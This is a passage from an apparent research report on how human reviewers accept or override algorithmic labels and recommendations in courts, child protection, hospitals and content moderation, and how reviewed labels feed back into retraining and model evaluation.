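To get around the selective-labels problem, the researchers relied on the court's almost random assignment of cases, which gave all the judges similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so the misconduct rate among those they released was close to the rate for the whole group. Where no judge released everyone, the researchers extended the trend across judges. If judges who released 80% of a group saw misconduct in 12% of those released, and judges who released 90% saw it in 14%, extending a straight line to 100% would give a rate of 16% for the whole group.

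They then compared each judge with the software at the same release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they compared those defendants with the 85% whom the software rated least risky. This separates skill from leniency, since a judge who releases more people will see more misconduct even if she ranks defendants perfectly.

On average, the misconduct rate among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the software had chosen the same number of people to release. About 90% of judges did worse than the software, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better.

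The better and weaker judges overrode the software at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the override rate could not identify the better ones. The two groups differed in how they used information that the software lacked. The weaker judges, for example, gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. This resembles a reviewer changing a correct label because the previous one was wrong, although the judges were reacting to a defendant's behaviour rather than a visible mistake by the software.

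These conclusions depend on the extrapolation. Without using the random assignment of cases, Angelova and colleagues could say only that somewhere between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the software. Other ways of extending the trend gave results similar to those of their main one. The method also assumes that judges have a single goal. That is reasonable for bail in this city, where the law lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, but it would not be reasonable for sentencing.

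### Sentencing judges with a different goal

In 2002, Virginia began using a risk score to recommend alternatives to jail or prison for some people convicted of drug, larceny and fraud felonies. Those with the lowest scores, originally about a quarter of those eligible, received the recommendation. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it, two groups that were nearly identical apart from the recommendation. Those who received it were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

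This comparison measures the recommendation's influence only near the cutoff. Of all the defendants the software recommended for an alternative, fewer than half received one. The overall use of jail and prison for nonviolent offenders didn't fall, there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

The judges consistently departed from the scores by being lenient with young defendants, a pattern that algorithm aversion alone doesn't explain. The scores rated young people as risky because they are more likely to reoffend, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because young people seem less to blame. Use of the scores raised young defendants' chance of going to jail or prison by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. The increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

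A lenient sentence for a 19-year-old can therefore be an error if the goal is to predict crime but correct if the goal is to punish fairly. Labelling has the same problem when a classifier has learned one definition of "threat" and the reviewer applies another. Counting the reviewer's changes as overcorrections would measure the difference between the definitions. In the published version of the Virginia study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that strictly following the recommendations would have incarcerated fewer people but increased sentences for the young.

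Screeners' discretion seems to have reduced racial disparities in Allegheny County, but judges' discretion didn't reduce them in Virginia. In the Virginia courts where the score had the most influence, the gap between Black and white defendants widened. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score.

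### A trial that followed every child

A randomized trial avoids some of these difficulties, especially if researchers can observe outcomes whatever the official decides. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial in a US child protection agency, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that estimated a child's risk of entering foster care. They consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions.

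Grimon and Mills measured harm using statewide hospital records, which cover children whether or not the agency investigated their families. Children had 21% fewer hospitalizations for injuries when teams could see the score. The agency didn't investigate more families overall, so the improvement came from a change in which families it investigated.

The teams achieved this by investigating more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those in better health. Surprisingly, they didn't investigate more of the children with high scores. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from having to piece together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed in the family and whether a visit would help. Consistent with this, meeting notes show that teams with access to the score discussed different things, and the gains were concentrated in complicated cases.

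Researchers who judged these workers by how closely they followed the score would have missed the benefit. A suggested label might likewise help a reviewer by drawing her attention to part of a post, even if she then rejects the label.

The trial had no group in which the software decided alone, which would have been illegal and impractical. The claim that workers with the score did better than the score alone therefore rests on statistical estimates, while the fall in injuries comes from the experiment itself. Hospital records also omit harm that nobody treats, and they don't show whether any particular override was right. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income were about half as large with the tool, but this could be due to chance, and only 4% of the children were Black.

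A similar tool had weaker effects in another study. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, examined a county in the western United States whose computer system could display the score in morning meetings but not afternoon ones. They used about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023 to compare how morning and afternoon decisions changed. When the score was available, teams investigated fewer low-risk families and sent more of the families they did investigate to a less intrusive process. Decisions about higher-risk families didn't change, and the effects faded over time.

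Vaithianathan led the development of the tool in Grimon and Mills's trial, so she has a stake in how such tools are judged, though these results do little to support them. Some of the fading may be due to this study's design. If workers applied in the afternoon what they had learned from the score in the morning, the difference between the two sessions would shrink even though the tool was still influencing them.

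### Hospital alerts and moderation queues

Child protection teams and bail judges consider each case that comes before them. In hospitals and on social media platforms, software may raise more flags than reviewers have time to examine, which makes the override rate even harder to interpret.

Suppose prescribing software gives a doctor 1,000 warnings, of which 50 concern a real danger, and she dismisses 900. Those 900 could include none of the real warnings or all 50, so her overcorrection rate o could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. To calculate it, the hospital has to find out how many of the dismissed warnings were real.

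Staff who face many false alarms may start to dismiss true ones, a problem known as alarm fatigue. It can come from a loss of trust or a lack of time. Suppose monitors on a ward raise 100 alarms per shift, of which 40 are real, and a nurse has time to check 80 of them, chosen roughly at random. She finds 32 real problems. The hospital then makes the monitors more sensitive, and they raise 400 alarms, of which 48 are real. She can still check only 80, so she now finds about 10 real problems.

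The monitors detect eight more problems per shift, but the nurse responds to 22 fewer. Her opinion of the monitors hasn't changed in this example. If the false alarms also persuaded her that checking was pointless and she checked only 40 alarms, she would find about five problems. The hospital would see that she ignored 90% of alarms, but couldn't tell from that figure how much was due to distrust and how much to lack of time.

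In content moderation, the reversal rate depends heavily on which flags moderators see. Suppose a classifier flags 10,000 posts. The platform automatically removes the 8,000 posts the classifier is most confident about, and 4% of those removals are wrong. It sends the other 2,000 posts to moderators. The classifier wrongly flagged 40% of these, and the moderators reverse 600 flags.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
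|---|---|---|
| Reversals among reviewed flags | 600 ÷ 2,000 | 30% |
| Reversals among all flags | 600 ÷ 10,000 | 6% |
| Wrong flags among all flags | (320 + 800) ÷ 10,000 | 11% |

Neither reversal rate matches the classifier's error rate or measures how well the moderators did. If 500 of the 600 reversals were correct, u would be 38% and o would be 8%. If only 400 were correct, u would be 50% and o would be 17%. Sending moderators higher-confidence flags would lower the reversal rate among reviewed flags even if neither the classifier nor the moderators changed.

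Appeals also create a selective-labels problem. If the platform wrongly removes the bus passenger's post and he doesn't appeal, nobody discovers the mistake. But the missing information is much easier to recover than in a bail case, where the court can't find out how a jailed defendant would have behaved. If the platform keeps the removed post, it can show it to another reviewer without the classifier's label.

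### Why behaviour at work differs from behaviour in experiments

In the flight task, students followed most of the wrong instructions. Allegheny County's screeners departed from their software much more readily. Bail judges rejected more than half of the recommendations to jail defendants, and Virginia's judges used their scores less over time. These differences don't prove that professionals are less prone to automation bias, because the tasks, software and definitions of error also differed. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but the evidence for them is uneven.

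**Experience.** Allegheny's first users had learned to screen reports without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think this helped them, though they could not test it. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child abuse hotline workers, offers some support. Less experienced staff followed the score more closely than senior staff who had worked without the tool. Senior staff were also far more likely to investigate at any given score, so they may have had a lower threshold for acting. The finding does not show that senior staff were right more often, and experience was not randomly assigned.

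**Outside information.** Officials often know things that the software doesn't, such as what a caller has just said about a child. Workers in the child protection trial seem to have used such knowledge well. In the bail study, all the judges had information that the software lacked, but most of them made worse decisions when they acted on it. Experiments and field studies agree more on this topic than on others, since Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, also found that people overrode advice when other evidence contradicted it.

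De-Arteaga and colleagues cite laboratory research in which social accountability reduced automation bias. In courts, public scrutiny may increase it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow algorithmic recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed.

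A recommendation can also protect an official who wants to be lenient. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that these recommendations reduced judges' liability for mistakes.

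Stevenson and Doleac propose something similar for Virginia's separate risk score for sex offenders. Its recommendations could only lengthen sentences, yet sentences became shorter on average after it was introduced. A low score may have shielded judges from some of the blame if a person they treated leniently reoffended. Participants in an experiment don't need this protection when nobody gets blamed for the result.

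**Workload.** Experiments have linked time pressure to over-reliance, but the field studies here compared decisions with and without a score or recommendation and did not vary officials' caseloads. Limited capacity can also force officials to choose between cases. Allegheny County investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it adopted the tool, probably because it had no staff to investigate more, so investigating a family with a low score may leave another family without a visit. Label reviewers don't face this limit, because labeling one post as hate speech doesn't stop them from giving another post the same label.

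## What happens when reviewed labels train or test the next model?

When a team retrains its classifier on reviewed labels, the next version learns from every wrong label the reviewers accepted. That version then proposes labels for a new batch of posts, which reviewers check. Whether an error disappears over several rounds depends on how often reviewers accept it and how the retrained classifier handles conflicting labels.

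### How an accepted error passes to the next model

In the earlier example of posts that quote abuse in order to report it, the classifier wrongly flagged 90% of the posts and reviewers accepted 60% of those flags, so 54% of the posts enter the training set labeled as hate speech. Suppose the posts are so similar that the classifier cannot separate the ones reviewers corrected from the rest.

One kind of classifier reproduces the proportions in its training data. It would wrongly flag 54% of such posts in the next batch. Reviewers would accept 60% of those flags, and 32% of the posts would enter the training set as hate speech. If x is the share of these posts that the classifier gets wrong, then:

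x in the next round = u × x

The error fades as long as u is below 1.

Many classifiers instead choose whichever label is more likely. Since 54% of the training labels for these posts are "hate speech", they would flag all such posts in the next batch. Reviewers would accept 60% of the flags, which is still a majority, so the error would persist. If reviewers had accepted only 40% of the flags from the start, 36% of the labels would be wrong and the retrained classifier would flag none of these posts.

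| Round | Copies proportions, u = 60% | Picks the likelier label, u = 60% | Picks the likelier label, u = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% wrongly flagged | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 32% | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 19% | 100% | 0% |

Both kinds of classifier fit a slightly longer formula. Let g be the retrained classifier's error rate on these posts divided by the error rate in its training labels:

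x in the next round = g × u × x

The error fades if g × u is below 1, persists if it equals 1 and grows if it is above 1. Because u cannot exceed 1, accepting wrong labels can at most keep an error at its current level, so the error grows only if training exaggerates it. In the second round of the middle column, g is 100 ÷ 54, or about 1.85, so g × u is 1.11 and the error rises from 90% to 100%.

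Errors fade more slowly when the team keeps old labels. Suppose the team retrains the classifier that copies proportions on all the reviewed batches so far each time. After five equal batches, 31% of the accumulated labels for these posts would be wrong. If the team trained on only the latest batch each time, 7% of the labels for these posts in the fifth batch would be wrong.

### What mistaken overrides do

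Scattered overrides are less harmful to the next model because they don't teach it a consistent wrong rule. Suppose each label on a certain kind of harmless post has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. A model that learned from one label would learn the wrong answer 10% of the time. With five labels, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time. The team can therefore solve the problem by collecting more labels.

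This is no longer true if the overrides favour one class, as the sceptical reviewer's did in the earlier example. A classifier that copied the proportions in her labels would flag too many harmless posts. If x is the share of harmless posts that it wrongly flags, then:

x in the next round = u × x + o × (1 − x)

Over many rounds, x settles at o ÷ (1 − u + o), even if the first classifier made no mistakes. This is 11% for the sceptical reviewer (u = 0.2, o = 0.10) and 2.4% for the trusting one (u = 0.6, o = 0.01). A high u makes old errors last longer, while o is the rate at which reviewers add new ones. With enough examples, a classifier that picks the likelier label would not reproduce a 10% minority of wrong labels.

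### When training exaggerates a lean

A model trained on slightly biased labels can amplify the bias. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked 50 people whether the average expression in a group of 12 faces, shown for half a second, was more sad or more happy. Half the groups were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their 5,000 answers gave that response for 65% of new groups.

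Glickman and Sharot suspected that the network was using the lean to compensate for unreliable labels, so they also trained it on other sets of labels. In the table, the lean is the amount by which the share of "more sad" answers exceeds 50%.

| Training labels | Accuracy of the labels | Lean in the labels | Lean in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
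| Correct, except for 3% switched to "more sad" | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random, with a slight lean | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

The network trained on random labels classified every group as sad. It had nothing to learn from the faces, so its best guess was always the more common label. Scattered overrides could therefore waste data and also give a small lean toward one label more influence, because they make the labels less informative. But the participants' answers were wrong 37% of the time, far more often than the labels in most of this report's examples, and the network trained on 97% accurate labels did not exaggerate the lean.

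Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied what happens when such a model keeps adding to its own training data. In each round of their simulations, the dataset gained m new labels from people and k labels from the current model, which nobody reviewed. They proved that the model's lean stays within a limit:

largest lean = (m + k) ÷ m × δ

Here δ is the most that training adds to the bias already in the data. The limit is 2δ if half the new labels come from the model and 5δ if 80% do. The proof assumes that δ doesn't increase as the dataset grows and that the model doesn't influence the labels people make themselves.

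The size of δ made a large difference in their experiments. In one, half of the computer-generated images showed dogs, and the first model labelled close to half as dogs. Over 90 rounds, that share rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. The model also became more accurate as the dataset grew tenfold.

In the other experiment, models described photographs of activities such as cooking. In the mostly female activities examined, 70% of the people in the labels were female, but the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, that rate rose to 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels and to 95% when it supplied half. For activities with a male majority, predictions shifted toward "male".

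Their formula can be extended to reviewed labels. If reviewers leave a share u of the lean in the model's labels and add none of their own, the limit becomes:

largest lean = (m + k) ÷ (m + k × (1 − u)) × δ

Review that removes 40% of the lean then has the same effect on the limit as replacing 40% of the model's labels with people's own. When the model proposes 80% of the new labels, review with a u of 0.6 reduces the limit from 5δ to 1.9δ. If the model proposes every label, the limit is δ ÷ (1 − u), or 2.5δ at a u of 0.6 and 10δ at a u of 0.9.

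### A simulated intensive-care unit

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated a loop in which people acted on a model's predictions. They trained models to predict which patients would die, using records of 31,269 intensive-care stays, about 10% of which ended in death. In the simulation, a clinician who trusts a false prediction of death gives the patient palliative care instead of treatment. The patient then dies, and the next model is trained on a record that seems to confirm the prediction.

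The simulation's trust level is the chance that a clinician follows such a prediction, so it works like u for false alarms. Predictions of survival never changed an outcome, because Adam and colleagues assumed that patients who were going to die would die even if treated.

The models started with a false-positive rate of 20%, so they predicted death for a fifth of the patients who would survive. When clinicians trusted every prediction, the true rate kept rising as the researchers updated the models. The researchers reset the cutoff after each update to hold the measured rate at 20%, but the data now recorded many false alarms as deaths, so they no longer counted as false. Leaving the cutoff unchanged made the problem worse.

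Lower trust slowed the rise. The clinicians' own false-positive rate had much less effect, with similar results from 1% to 20%. This is consistent with the idea that accepted model errors reinforce what the model already predicts more than people's independent errors do.

The false-positive rate rose fastest when each update used only the latest batch, and more slowly when the original records stayed in the training set. This is the opposite of the quoted-abuse example, where old labels prolonged the error. Old data helps when it predates the model's influence, but not when it contains the model's earlier mistakes.

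In one test, the AUC, a common measure of accuracy, stayed stable while the false-positive rate rose. The AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, whatever cutoff the hospital uses. It stayed stable because the model still ranked patients in much the same order, even though it placed more of them above the cutoff.

Adam and colleagues also tested a version in which clinicians trusted the model less as its false-positive rate rose. This helped with one type of model but not another. The clinicians learned the rate from uncorrupted data, which a team with only reviewed labels would not have.

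Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis. A label queue differs from it because a post stays harmless even if a reviewer wrongly confirms that it is hate speech, so someone can still correct the label later.

### When reviewers learn the model's errors

The formulas so far treat u as fixed, but reviewers may change as they work with a model. Glickman and Sharot tested this by having 50 new participants judge groups of faces alongside the network that answered "more sad" 65% of the time. In each of 300 trials, participants gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change theirs.

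Even participants' first answers shifted towards the network's. They answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the network and 56.3% on average while working with it, a difference of 0.84 standard deviations. By the last block of trials, they gave that answer 61.4% of the time. Another group saw answers from people instead of the network, and their first answers showed no clear change.

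Part of the effect came from participants' belief that the answers were from an AI. In the last block, the figure was 55.3% when participants thought the network was a person, and 54.6% when they saw human answers but thought these came from an AI.

The people who supplied the original labels were biased toward answering "more sad", but this bias mostly faded with practice. They gave that answer about 57% of the time in their first block and 52% afterwards. Because the network learned from all their answers, it passed on the early bias.

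A loop can also spread good judgement. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots was travelling to the right. After working with an accurate algorithm, they reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that overestimated the percentage by about 25 points raised their average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points.

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested whether people keep making an AI's mistake after they stop getting its help. Participants looked at images of tissue with dark and light cells and diagnosed a fictional disease by deciding which colour was more common. A simulated AI gave the wrong answer for every image with 40% dark and 60% light cells, and the right answer for all others.

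In the first experiment, 169 students classified 60 images, including ten of these difficult ones. Students with the AI got an average of 2.2 of the ten wrong, and students without it got 0.7 wrong (d = 0.59). Two further experiments, each with nearly 200 people, either withdrew or introduced the AI halfway through. The table shows error rates on the difficult images.

| Group | First phase | Second phase |
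|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: with AI, then without | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: without AI throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: with AI, then without | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: without AI, then with | 7% | 37% |

The task was easy, and participants made almost no errors on the other images. In the third experiment, 81% of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice. Participants who first did the task correctly without the AI made just as many errors once they had it as those who started with it.

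The AI's error also affected how people classified new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. In the second experiment, people who had worked with the AI classified 2.9 of five such images in the direction of its error, compared with 2.2 for people who had not (d = 0.37). In the third, the figures were 3.7 and 2.7 (d = 0.61).

These tests followed soon after people had used the AI, so they don't show how long the effect lasts. A follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), found that warnings reduced the effect, but warned participants still made more errors than people who had worked without AI. It also cites a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' decisions changed after repeated exposure to a model's predictions.

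If this happens in a label queue, reviewers may repeat the model's errors even when they label without seeing its output. A team that asks its most experienced reviewers to label a test set from scratch could then get labels biased towards the answers of the classifier they have been checking.

No study described here follows real reviewers through several rounds of retraining. Beck and colleagues warn that accepted errors could become embedded in later models, but they did not train a model on the labels from their experiment. Glickman and Sharot came closer by training a network on human judgements and showing its output to new people, but the original judgements were made without suggestions. The simulations cover many rounds but have no real reviewers.

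### When the test set favours one model

Reviewed labels can also distort a test, even if no one uses them for training. Suppose Model A sorts 1,000 test posts into two classes and gets 100 wrong. Reviewers accept 40 of the wrong labels and change none of the right ones, so the gold labels contain 40 errors, all made by Model A.

The team then uses these labels to compare Model A with Model B, which gets only 80 posts wrong. The two models make the same mistake on 30 posts. Assume that reviewers accepted Model A's wrong labels 40% of the time, whether or not Model B made the same mistake.

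| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True errors | 100 | 80 |
| Errors that the gold labels count as correct | 40 | 12 |
| Correct answers that the gold labels count as errors | 0 | 28 |
| Errors in the test | 60 | 96 |
| True accuracy | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| Accuracy in the test | 94.0% | 90.4% |

Model B is better but scores 3.6 points lower than Model A. The test counts 12 mistakes that Model B shares with Model A as correct, but it counts 28 of Model B's correct labels as wrong because the reviewers mislabelled those posts.

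Models related to Model A also benefit. Suppose Model C comes from the same developer, also makes 100 errors, and shares 80 of them with Model A. It would score 92.4% on the test, so it too would beat Model B.

Only the posts on which two models disagree affect their ranking. Model A is right on 50 of these posts and Model B on 70. If reviewers' mistakes don't depend on Model B's answers, Model A scores higher whenever:

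50 × (1 − 2o) > 70 × (1 − 2u)

If reviewers never change a right label, Model A scores higher on the test once u exceeds about 14%. If u and o are equal and below 50%, the gap between the models' scores shrinks, but the better model still scores higher. The number of wrong labels in a test therefore doesn't determine whether it ranks the models correctly. If o is much higher than u, the test can make Model A look worse than it is.

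Real annotators gave models this kind of advantage in both the parsing experiment and the study of community conversations.

Repeated retraining can make the problem worse if the test data comes from the same loop. *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems* (Khritankov, 2021) simulates a website that estimates house prices. With probability p, a user sets a price close to the site's estimate; otherwise, the original price stays in the data. The site regularly retrains its model on three quarters of the recent prices and uses the rest for testing.

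The models' scores on the test prices rose towards the maximum because more and more of those prices came from the models themselves. The scores rose faster as p, the share of users who followed the estimates, approached 1. When p was below one half, the scores sometimes stopped short of the maximum or even fell. A simple linear model started with a lower score than a more flexible one but overtook it after several rounds.

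House prices differ from labels because a seller who follows an estimate changes the actual asking price. Khritankov (2023), in *Positive feedback loops lead to concept drift in machine learning systems*, later separated how often people use a system from how closely they follow it. A reviewer who accepts a class label copies it exactly, so in labelling, reliance on the model can vary mainly in frequency.

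### Training on labels that nobody reviewed

When nobody reviews a model's labels, all its errors enter the dataset and no reviewer adds new ones, so u is 100% and o is 0. Reviewed labels usually contain fewer of the model's errors, but they may contain mistaken overrides. Reviewed labels are also easier to confuse with independent human judgements, because a person approved each one.

Training on unreviewed labels doesn't always produce a worse model. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Classifiers trained on about 25,000 labels from GPT-5.2 outperformed those trained on 3,800 human labels. The GPT-5.2 labels cost $28 and the human labels cost $316.

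The result depended on how the researchers asked for the labels. GPT-5.2 labelled 22% of comments as hostile when it was asked two separate questions, whether a comment referred to immigrants and whether it portrayed them negatively, and 30% when it was asked a single question. Human annotators, who answered the same two questions, labelled 22% of the comments in the test set as hostile.

The study covered only one round of training and did not feed the new classifiers' output back into GPT-5.2, so it provides little evidence about repeated loops. But unlike the test of Models A and B, its test was fair to both kinds of classifier, because crowdworkers labelled the 1,200 test comments independently of GPT-5.2. If they had corrected GPT-5.2's labels instead, any errors they accepted would have favoured the classifiers trained on its output. An expert who relabelled 120 of the comments without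 seeing the crowdworkers' answers agreed with the majority label on 88%.

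## Which review designs reduce both errors?

Many remedies for automation bias make reviewers more sceptical of every label, including the right ones. Since the reviewed error rate is e·u + (1 − e)·o, a design that lowers u but raises o reduces total errors only if:

e × (fall in u) > (1 − e) × (rise in o)

Some review designs lead people to accept fewer wrong labels but override more correct ones. If the classifier mislabels 10% of posts, such a design reduces total errors only if the share of wrong labels accepted falls by more than nine percentage points for each point that the share of correct labels overridden rises. If the classifier mislabels 40%, a fall of more than 1.5 points is enough. The same design can therefore reduce errors on posts that the classifier often gets wrong and increase them on the rest, so it matters which posts people review as well as what they see.

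### Sending only doubtful items to people

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested both choices in fact-checking experiments at Google DeepMind. Raters judged the accuracy of 1,918 individual sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters had already judged each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the gold label.

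The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to check facts. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, assessed each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted answers and kept the most common verdict. The rater's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict.

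In the first experiment, 475 crowdworkers checked the sentences without AI help. The table compares their accuracy with that of the AI rater and of two ways of dividing the work.

| Who decided | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| One crowdworker | 75.1% |
| Majority of crowdworkers | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater when confident, unaided majority otherwise | 89.3% |
| AI rater when confident, majority with search evidence otherwise | 91.3% |

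(An appendix gives 84.7% for the crowdworkers' majority, which is still below the AI rater.)

The AI's label stood wherever its confidence was above 62%. The other 280 sentences, 15% of the material, went to people, whose majority label was right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the AI. This produced a net gain of about 30 correct labels. The researchers chose the cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the combined accuracy of 89.3% may be slightly too high, but a range of other cutoffs also beat the AI alone.

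Routing only low-confidence labels to reviewers leaves confident mistakes uncorrected. The published percentages imply that the AI rater made about 236 errors, about 125 of them in sentences that nobody reviewed, so even perfect reviewers would have raised accuracy only to 93.5%. A classifier that reacts to insults may be very confident in its label for the bus passenger's post, and this rule would then never send the post to a person. A team that routes by confidence still needs to audit some of the confident labels.

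### What to show the reviewer

The researchers then asked whether the AI's work could help people with the 280 doubtful sentences, even though its verdicts on them were worse than people's own. They compared ten groups of about 72 raters each. One group worked unaided. Eight each saw a different combination of the AI's search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence score. The last group saw two complete AI analyses that argued for opposite verdicts.

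| What raters saw | Wrong when the AI was right (o) | Wrong when the AI was wrong (u) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 29% | 39% | 67% |
| Search results and quotations | 21% | 36% | 73% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 14% | about 55% | 70% |

(The 55% is calculated from the other published figures. Raters in the first two rows never saw the AI's verdict, so their u and o show only how often they reached the wrong answer.)

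Search results with quotations were the only form of help that improved raters' accuracy when the AI was right without clearly reducing it when the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict improved accuracy more when the AI was right but seriously reduced it when the AI was wrong, and confidence scores did not prevent this. Raters who saw only a verdict and a confidence score also did worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. Those who saw only a verdict did worse too, but that drop could have been chance. All the assisted raters had read warnings that the AI might mislead them.

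Search results without the selected quotations made no clear difference. Neither did the opposing arguments, which gave raters twice as much text as any other display. Every form of help slowed raters, and search results alone slowed them most.

Compared with showing the verdict, hiding it lowered u by about 19 points but raised o by about 7. That exchange was worth making because the AI was wrong on 40% of these sentences. If the rates in the table held for all sentences, the best policy would depend on the AI's error rate:

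- below about 24%, keep the AI's verdict without review
- above about 26%, give people the evidence and hide the verdict

Showing people the verdict would be the best choice only in the narrow range between the two cutoffs. People would probably do better on easier sentences, so the cutoffs would move, but the calculation shows why routing and hiding the verdict work well together.

It also shows why u alone can mislead a team. If one rater with search evidence reviewed each doubtful sentence, u across the whole dataset would be about 70%, because most of the AI's errors would go unreviewed or remain after review. But o would be only about 2%, and the final labels would be more accurate than the AI's.

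### When raters gain practice

In a later set of experiments, the same pool of raters had improved. Unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. The table shows individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences.

| What raters saw | Earlier experiments | Later experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 74.1% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | No clear difference from unaided |
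| Everything, including verdict and confidence | No clear difference from unaided | 70.0% |

Search evidence stopped helping, and the fullest display became harmful. Raters who were right 74% of the time could lose more accuracy by following an AI that was right 60% of the time. Practice may not explain all of the raters' improvement, since the more capable ones may also have been more likely to return.

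It is unclear how much of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% came from the evidence, because the 89.3% result came from raters in the first experiment, while the experiment that produced the 91.3% was open to people who had taken part before. In the later experiments, routing reached 90.3% with unaided majorities and 90.5% with search evidence. Routing has firmer support, because it beat the AI alone with both newer and more practised raters.

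Gemini 1.5 Pro is an old model. People would probably outperform a more accurate AI rater on fewer sentences, so a team that upgrades its model would have to choose the cutoff again.

### Answering before seeing the label

Some designs try to stop people from accepting a suggestion before they have thought about it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, call these "cognitive forcing functions". They showed 199 crowdworkers photographs of meals and asked which ingredient to replace to reduce carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

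| | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong suggestion (u) | 64% | 48% |
| Chose wrongly when the suggestion was right (o) | about 28% | about 33% |
| Chose correctly when the suggestion was wrong | 8% | 27% |
| Overall accuracy | 56% | 57% |

(The o figures are calculated from the two accuracy rows.)

The forcing designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but overall accuracy barely changed because people also made less use of correct ones. On questions the AI got wrong, people using these designs still did worse than people without any AI, who answered 49% correctly.

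By these figures, the forcing designs would reduce accuracy if the AI were wrong on fewer than about 21% of questions. If it were wrong on 10%, they would add about 19 correct answers per 1,000 questions and lose about 45. A project with a good classifier should therefore be cautious about using them for the whole queue.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly in their results, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting. The benefit was clearer among people who enjoy demanding thinking. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a later experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

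Asking people to answer first may raise o because they then have an answer to defend, as the radiologists reading knee scans did. A team can avoid this by asking someone else to settle disagreements. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at the language-learning company Duolingo in which annotators in 11 languages decided what short sentences revealed about the speaker, such as being a parent or a vegetarian. The annotators made their own judgements before anyone considered the model's labels. A senior expert then checked a random sample, along with selected cases in which the annotator and the model disagreed, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

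Extending an earlier example shows how this could reduce both errors. A two-class model mislabels 100 of 1,000 posts. An annotator who doesn't see the model's labels misjudges 15% of the posts, and her errors are independent of the model's. If she saw the model's label first, her u would be 40% and her o 5%. In both cases, an expert who doesn't know which label came from the model settles every disagreement and is right 95% of the time.

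| | She sees the model label first | She labels blind |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements sent to the expert | 105 | 220 |
| Wrong labels on which she and the model agree | 40 | 15 |
| Expert's mistakes | about 5 | 11 |
| **Total errors** | **about 45** | **26** |

Blind labelling leaves fewer errors even though the reviewer is less accurate than the model, because her mistakes show up as disagreements with the model. It takes her longer and doubles the expert's work. It would also reduce errors less if she and the model tended to misjudge the same posts.

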